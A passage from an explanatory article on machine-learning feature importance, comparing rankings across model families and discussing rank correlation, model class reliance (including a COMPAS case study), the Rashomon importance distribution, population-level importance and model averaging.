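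Blesch and colleagues simulated outcomes that depended on whether each feature was in the middle of its range. Their test found strong effects every time with a forest, a neural network or a support vector machine (another flexible type of model), but not with a linear regression. Weak signals also lead to missed effects in flexible models, as they did for the forests in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

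Scikit-learn therefore advises checking a model's performance on held-out data before computing importance scores. Good performance is necessary for meaningful scores but not sufficient. The Boston regression predicted test prices well but still produced absurd scores, because the scores relied on predictions for impossible houses, which the test set did not contain.

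## Do importance scores agree across model families?

Two importance rankings of the same features can differ because they use different scores or describe different models. Both happen with the ice-cream kiosk, where the best predictor uses the thermometer but the owner's model uses the weather app.

| Model and score | Thermometer | Weather app | School holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor, permutation importance | 200 | 0 | 50 |
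| Best predictor, refit importance | 9 | 0 | 25 |
| Owner's model, permutation importance | 0 | 182 | 50 |

The thermometer ranks first by permutation importance but second by refit importance, even though the full model is the same. Switching to the owner's model while still using permutation importance reverses the whole ranking. The owner's model is nearly as accurate as the best predictor, removing 116 units of error compared with 125.

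Comparing feature importance across model families requires using the same score for all of them. Attolico used a different score for each family, so if the rankings differ, we can't tell whether the models learned different things or the scores measure different things.

### Comparing ranks instead of raw values

The same score can have different units in different models. SHAP values are in the units of the model's output, which is a probability for a random forest and usually the log-odds for a boosted classifier. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer*, for example, reports SHAP values on the log-odds scale and warns that, unlike regression coefficients, they are not adjusted associations. Coefficients have signs and depend on the predictors' units. Scikit-learn scales MDI scores to add up to 1, so each feature's score depends on all the others.

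Researchers therefore usually compare ranks. If $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s ranks in two models and there are $p$ features, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{p\,(p^2-1)}.$$

Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* uses it to compare five classifiers in pairs because it measures whether they rank the 12 features in the same order, rather than whether their scores are linearly related.

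Rank correlation gives the bottom of a ranking as much weight as the top. Suppose two models rank 100 features, of which only five matter. Both put those five first in the same order and rank the 95 noise features at random. Their expected rank correlation is 0.14. Now suppose two other models agree only on which 50 features belong in the upper half and order each half at random. Their expected correlation is 0.75, but their top-ten lists share only two features on average.

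Top-k overlap is the share of features that two top-k lists have in common. It ignores the order within the lists, and its chance level depends on the number of features. With four features, any two top-three lists share at least two, so the overlap is always at least two-thirds. Neither measure accounts for the gaps between scores. Two features that score 0.101 and 0.100 in one model can swap ranks in another, even though the difference is unimportant.

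### What the comparisons found

*Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (Mahdian, Ender and Pardy, 2026) compared SHAP rankings from 21 models, including linear regressions, tree ensembles, support vector machines, neural networks and nearest-neighbour methods. Electrospinning uses an electric field to draw a polymer solution into very thin fibres. Using data from 96 experiments, the models predicted fibre diameter from the solution's concentration, the voltage, the flow rate and the distance to the collector.

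All 21 models ranked concentration first. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.58, and the average overlap of their top-three lists was 0.78. These figures are about what one would expect if the models agreed on concentration and ordered the other three features at random, which would give an average rank correlation of 0.60 and an average overlap of 0.78.

The published averages and standard deviations of the ranks are enough to work out how many models gave each of the other features each rank.

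| Feature | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow rate | 10 models | 3 models | 8 models |
| Voltage | 9 models | 3 models | 9 models |
| Distance to collector | 2 models | 15 models | 4 models |

Distance ranked third of four features in most models, while second place varied between flow rate and voltage. Mahdian and colleagues call distance "moderately stable", but a stable rank does not show that distance matters more than flow rate.

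The study provides little evidence about larger problems because it covers only one polymer and four features, one of which dominates. Several of the 21 models are closely related, such as ridge, lasso and the elastic net, so their importance scores are not independent. Tree ensembles reached an $R^2$ of nearly 0.9, while the neural networks were less accurate and gave less stable results. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from models that fitted the data badly.

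A comparison between families also needs a baseline, because rankings can change when the same model is trained again. *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* retrained one neural network with 20 random seeds on synthetic data. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.94 for the top 20 features, and the top seven were the same in every run. Mahdian and colleagues report no such baseline. Their dataset has only 96 rows, so new data might change the rankings considerably even within one family.

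Models agree more easily on which features are important when those features are strongly predictive. In *Machine Learning and SHAP for Morphological Feature Identification of Longjing Tea Straightness*, three models had the same top three features. Each feature separated straight from bent leaves very well on its own, so any competent model would probably have found them.

The software used to calculate importance scores also introduces differences between them. *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods* found low correlations between most of the Shapley calculations it compared. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, a general-purpose sampling method, were among the exceptions, with a correlation of 0.97. Mahdian and colleagues used TreeSHAP for tree models and KernelSHAP for all others, so the choice of software may have had little effect on their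 results.

In 2021, Mirka Saarela and Susanne Jauhiainen compared a broader set of classifiers and also found large differences across importance measures and models. Galiş, Onchiş and Real Jurado (2026) cite this comparison in *Ψ-Resilience* as a reason to interpret such scores cautiously.

Linear regressions and random forests should agree when features are independent and have linear effects. Scornet showed that MDI and permutation importance follow the squared standardized coefficients in that case. The models can disagree when features are correlated. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, extrapolation raised two features' scores in the forest but not in the regression.

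### Why equally accurate models rely on different features

When features carry overlapping information, a model can rely on any of them and predict about equally well. In the city where the data record floor area twice, least squares gives each of the two floor-area features a coefficient of about 0.25. A model that uses only one of them, with a coefficient of 0.5, has an error just 0.17% higher.

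The following table gives reliance as Fisher and colleagues' ratio of errors, where 1 means no reliance.

| Linear model of rents | Reliance on the first record | Reliance on both records together |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| First record only | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Second record only | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| All models within 0.2% of the lowest error | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 1.72 |

With these data, good models can differ widely in how much they rely on the first record, but all of them must rely on floor area. Model families would therefore seem to disagree if compared feature by feature, but not if compared by groups of related features.

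Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. It can occur even without features that are near-copies of each other. In Haury and colleagues' study, models using random gene lists predicted relapse about as well as those using selected genes, so models could use very different genes with little loss of accuracy.

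### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the whole range of reliance among good models. The analyst first chooses a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the reference model's:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \mathbb{E}[L(f)]\le \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\text{ref}})]+\epsilon\}.$$

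Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature within this set, as in the bottom row of the rent table. If the upper end is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and the analyst can drop it with little loss in performance. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on it. The range depends on the class and the tolerance, but not on the training algorithm.

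Their main application is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will commit further crimes. Its formula is secret, but journalists had published its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Fisher and colleagues used 3,373 of these cases to ask how much COMPAS might rely on race and sex. They used race, sex, age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony to predict the COMPAS score itself, not new crimes.

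The model class was a flexible form of regression that compares each defendant with 500 reference cases. The tolerance was 10% of the cross-validated error. The results below are for the remaining 2,873 cases.

| Features shuffled together | Reference model | Range among good models | 95% bootstrap interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

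Some good models used neither race nor sex, and shuffling both raised the error of any good model by at most 56%. Every good model relied substantially on the other three features. A single model's score of 1.09 could not have ruled out that another, equally good model depended heavily on race.

COMPAS may not belong to the chosen class, so to draw a conclusion about COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues also assume that the class contains at least one good model that relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does, including through related variables missing from the data. They count prior offences among the acceptable features, but prior convictions can act as a proxy for race when the police arrest some groups disproportionately. A low score for race therefore does not show that the tool treats racial groups fairly.

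The range can also miss the true reliance if the model class is too simple. Fisher and colleagues simulated outcomes with increasingly curved relationships and computed the range for linear models. The range's bootstrap intervals contained the true reliance at least 95% of the time up to moderate curvature, but coverage fell below that level as curvature increased further. More data generally made such failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. The intervals were still more robust than ordinary bootstrap intervals for a single linear model, but typically two to four times as wide.

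### The Rashomon importance distribution

The set of good models can change greatly from one sample to another. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from an artificial data set with 124 rows and found every good small decision tree for each sample. Some samples had ten such trees and others had more than ten thousand. The importance of one relevant feature, where zero means no reliance, ranged across the good trees from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst with only the first sample would conclude that good models can ignore the feature, while an analyst with only the second would conclude that they all rely on it.

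Their method combines the samples instead of choosing one:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample and find all the good models for it.
2. Compute the feature's importance in each of these models.
3. For every value $k$, record the share of the models in which the importance is at most $k$.
4. Repeat for many samples and average the shares.

With $B$ samples and $\mathcal{R}_b$ as the set of good models for sample $b$, the estimate is

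$$\widehat{\text{RID}}_j(k)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\text{number of models in }\mathcal{R}_b\text{ with importance at most }k}{\text{number of models in }\mathcal{R}_b}.$$

The result is a distribution, so an analyst can see which values are common as well as which are possible. Each sample has the same total weight, however many good models it has. But every model within a sample counts equally, so a large family of nearly identical trees can dominate.

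Donnelly and colleagues compared intervals from this distribution with the true formula's permutation importance on 500 new data sets. In four simulations, the intervals contained the true formula's score about 95% of the time. Each competing method almost always missed it for at least one feature.

They then looked for genes that predict how active HIV is in infected cells. The gene LINC00486 had positive importance with a probability of 78%, the highest of any gene. With model class reliance, it was unclear whether a good model has to use this gene, because the measure's range included zero in 96% of the bootstrap samples. The finding is new, and the gene has a plausible link to the virus through a protein that regulates it.

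The 14,614 cells came from only two people, and resampling cells cannot show how results would vary between people. The researchers also kept only the 100 features that individually best predicted the outcome, which could exclude a gene that matters only in combination with another.

Computation limits both approaches. At publication, researchers could list or describe all the good models only for a few classes, such as small decision trees, linear regressions and generalized linear models. Neither method can yet account for every good neural network. With 100 features, finding the good trees and their scores took an average of 52 minutes per bootstrap sample, and the HIV analysis used 738 samples.

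### Importance as a property of the population

Another approach is to define importance without reference to any fitted model. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, compare the best possible predictor that uses all features with the best possible one that lacks the feature of interest:

$$\psi_j = V(f_0)-V(f_{0,-j}).$$

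$V$ is a measure of predictive performance, such as $R^2$ or accuracy, and $f_0$ and $f_{0,-j}$ are the functions that maximize it with and without feature $j$. This is refit importance with ideal models. The kiosk's thermometer has an importance of 9 in units of squared error, whether or not anyone has trained a model. Forests, neural networks and regressions are then different ways to estimate the same number, so any difference between their estimates is estimation error.

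An analyst estimates it by training one flexible model with the feature and another without it, then subtracting the second model's performance from the first's. Both models will be imperfect, but small imperfections have little effect because $f_0$ maximizes $V$, and $V$ is nearly flat near its maximum. If a model differs from the ideal by 0.1 on some scale, the loss in performance is proportional to the square, 0.01.

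The random error from having only $n$ rows shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. The error from the imperfect model depends on the square of the model's distance from the ideal, so it becomes negligible by comparison if that distance shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. If this and some further conditions hold, the analyst can calculate valid confidence intervals even with machine-learning models. Williamson and colleagues use a separate test for whether an importance is exactly zero.

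The definition still depends on the choice of $V$. Suppose half of a driving school's learners practise at home, and 90% of those who practise pass, compared with 60% of those who don't. The best guess is "pass" for everyone, so knowing who practised adds nothing to accuracy, but it explains 12% of the variance in results. Two analysts with the same data and ideal models can therefore disagree about whether practice matters if one uses accuracy and the other $R^2$.

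Population importance also measures only conditional association. Each of the two near-copies of floor area has almost no importance, because the other provides nearly the same information. An analyst who wants to credit features for information they share would need a different population quantity, such as Shapley values that divide the performance of the best predictors among the features.

### Averaging models before computing importance

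In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) doubt that modern models improve fast enough with sample size $n$ to meet Williamson and colleagues' condition. They cite theory in which the error of large neural networks with $d$ features typically shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. That is too slow whenever there are more than two features, unless the data have a simpler hidden structure. Random forests behave similarly.

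If the models are too far from ideal, their errors dominate the estimate. For refit importance,

$$\hat\psi_j-\psi_j=\mathcal{E}_{-j}-\mathcal{E}+\text{sampling error},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the amount by which the full model's error exceeds that of the best possible model, and $\mathcal{E}_{-j}$ is the same amount for the model without the feature. The score is too high if removing the feature makes the remaining problem harder to learn, and too low if it makes it easier.

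Averaging the scores of many models does not remove this bias, because every score contains it. Averaging the models' predictions before computing the score can reduce it. Suppose the true value for a row is 10, and two models predict 8 and 12. Each prediction has a squared error of 4, so their average error is 4. The average prediction is 10, which has no error.

For squared error, Paillard and colleagues show that combining $B$ models before computing refit importance multiplies the main part of the error by

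$$r+\frac{1-r}{B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the models' outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. Models that make the same mistakes gain little, and no amount of averaging helps if the whole class is unable to represent the relationship.

In tests with neural networks on three simulated problems, each with 20 features and 512 rows, combining predictions first gave more accurate importance scores and better separated relevant features from irrelevant ones in all three. The same advantage appeared with SAGE. It was small for both ordinary and conditional permutation importance, because these scores are the difference between two errors of the same model, so most of the excess cancels.

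The researchers predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 UK Biobank participants. They kept the 50 proteins with the strongest linear association and trained ten boosted-tree models. The combined model had an $R^2$ of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.54 for the individual models. Two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, stood out in the combined model's importance scores, but their averaged scores across the separate models were not clearly different from zero.

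That comparison probably overstates the benefit of averaging. The ten models had very different settings, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1, and each was trained on a bootstrap sample. A single well-tuned model trained on all the rows might have come closer to the combined one.

The result of Paillard and colleagues conflicts less than it appears to with the work of Donnelly and colleagues, who average the scores of many models. Paillard and colleagues present it as a correction, but Donnelly and colleagues' experiments used permutation importance, for which the order of averaging matters little. The two methods also measure different things: a combined model gives one estimate of a population quantity, while the Rashomon distribution describes how much good models differ, which is useful to someone who has to judge a model she cannot inspect.

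### Is there a right answer to compare with?

Takefuji (2025), in *Reevaluating feature importance in machine learning*, argues that feature importance has no ground truth and that SHAP inherits biases from the model it explains. He recommends computing two rank correlations between each feature and the outcome, Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau, with p-values.

A flawed model can produce misleading SHAP values. A forest that relies on passenger IDs gives them large SHAP values, and a regression that predicts negative house prices produces absurd SHAP values. Agreement between models doesn't prove that a score is right, because all of them may miss the same relationship or use the same proxy.

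Importance has a true value once the analyst has stated the target quantity. For example, Williamson and colleagues' $\psi_j$ is as well defined in the population as a correlation is. With real data, an analyst has to estimate either one from a sample. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the formula that generates the data and can therefore calculate the true value.

Galiş and colleagues ran such a test on 1,000 simulated rows with 30 correlated features, ten of which affected an outcome with three to six classes. They defined a feature's true importance as the overall size of its coefficients across the classes. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the true importance, averaged over five runs.

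| Score | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Permutation importance | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Refit importance | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| F-score | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Mutual information | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Like Takefuji's tests, the F-score assesses one feature at a time, by comparing its average between classes. It did about as well as SHAP, which supports him to some extent. However, the simulated effects were linear and had no interactions, the conditions in which such tests work best. Refit importance may have done badly partly because Galiş and colleagues measured the errors on the training rows. It also measures what a feature adds to the others, which differs from the size of its coefficients.

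Donnelly and colleagues' four simulations are harder for tests that examine one feature at a time. Five methods, including the Rashomon distribution and the permutation and impurity scores of random forests, separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, but Pearson's and Spearman's correlations with the outcome did not. In one simulation, the outcome is positive if $X_1=X_2$ or $X_5=1$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and each takes the same set of values with equal probability, they matter only together, like the two fair coins, so no correlation test can detect either one.

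Takefuji's tests therefore change the target quantity to marginal association, and they measure only the part of it that consistently rises or falls. They would assign no importance to the berry trader's bowl, or to temperature in a household that uses electricity for both heating and cooling. The number of rooms in the city would get a clear positive score, although it adds nothing once the floor area is known.

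P-values do not solve this problem, since with enough rows even a trivial correlation is statistically significant. Marginal measures are more useful alongside model-based scores than in place of them. *Self-reported binary gender prediction from personality traits* compares permutation importance and SHAP with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If a trait has a large d but low permutation importance, other traits may carry the same information, and the analyst can check this by shuffling the trait and those others together.
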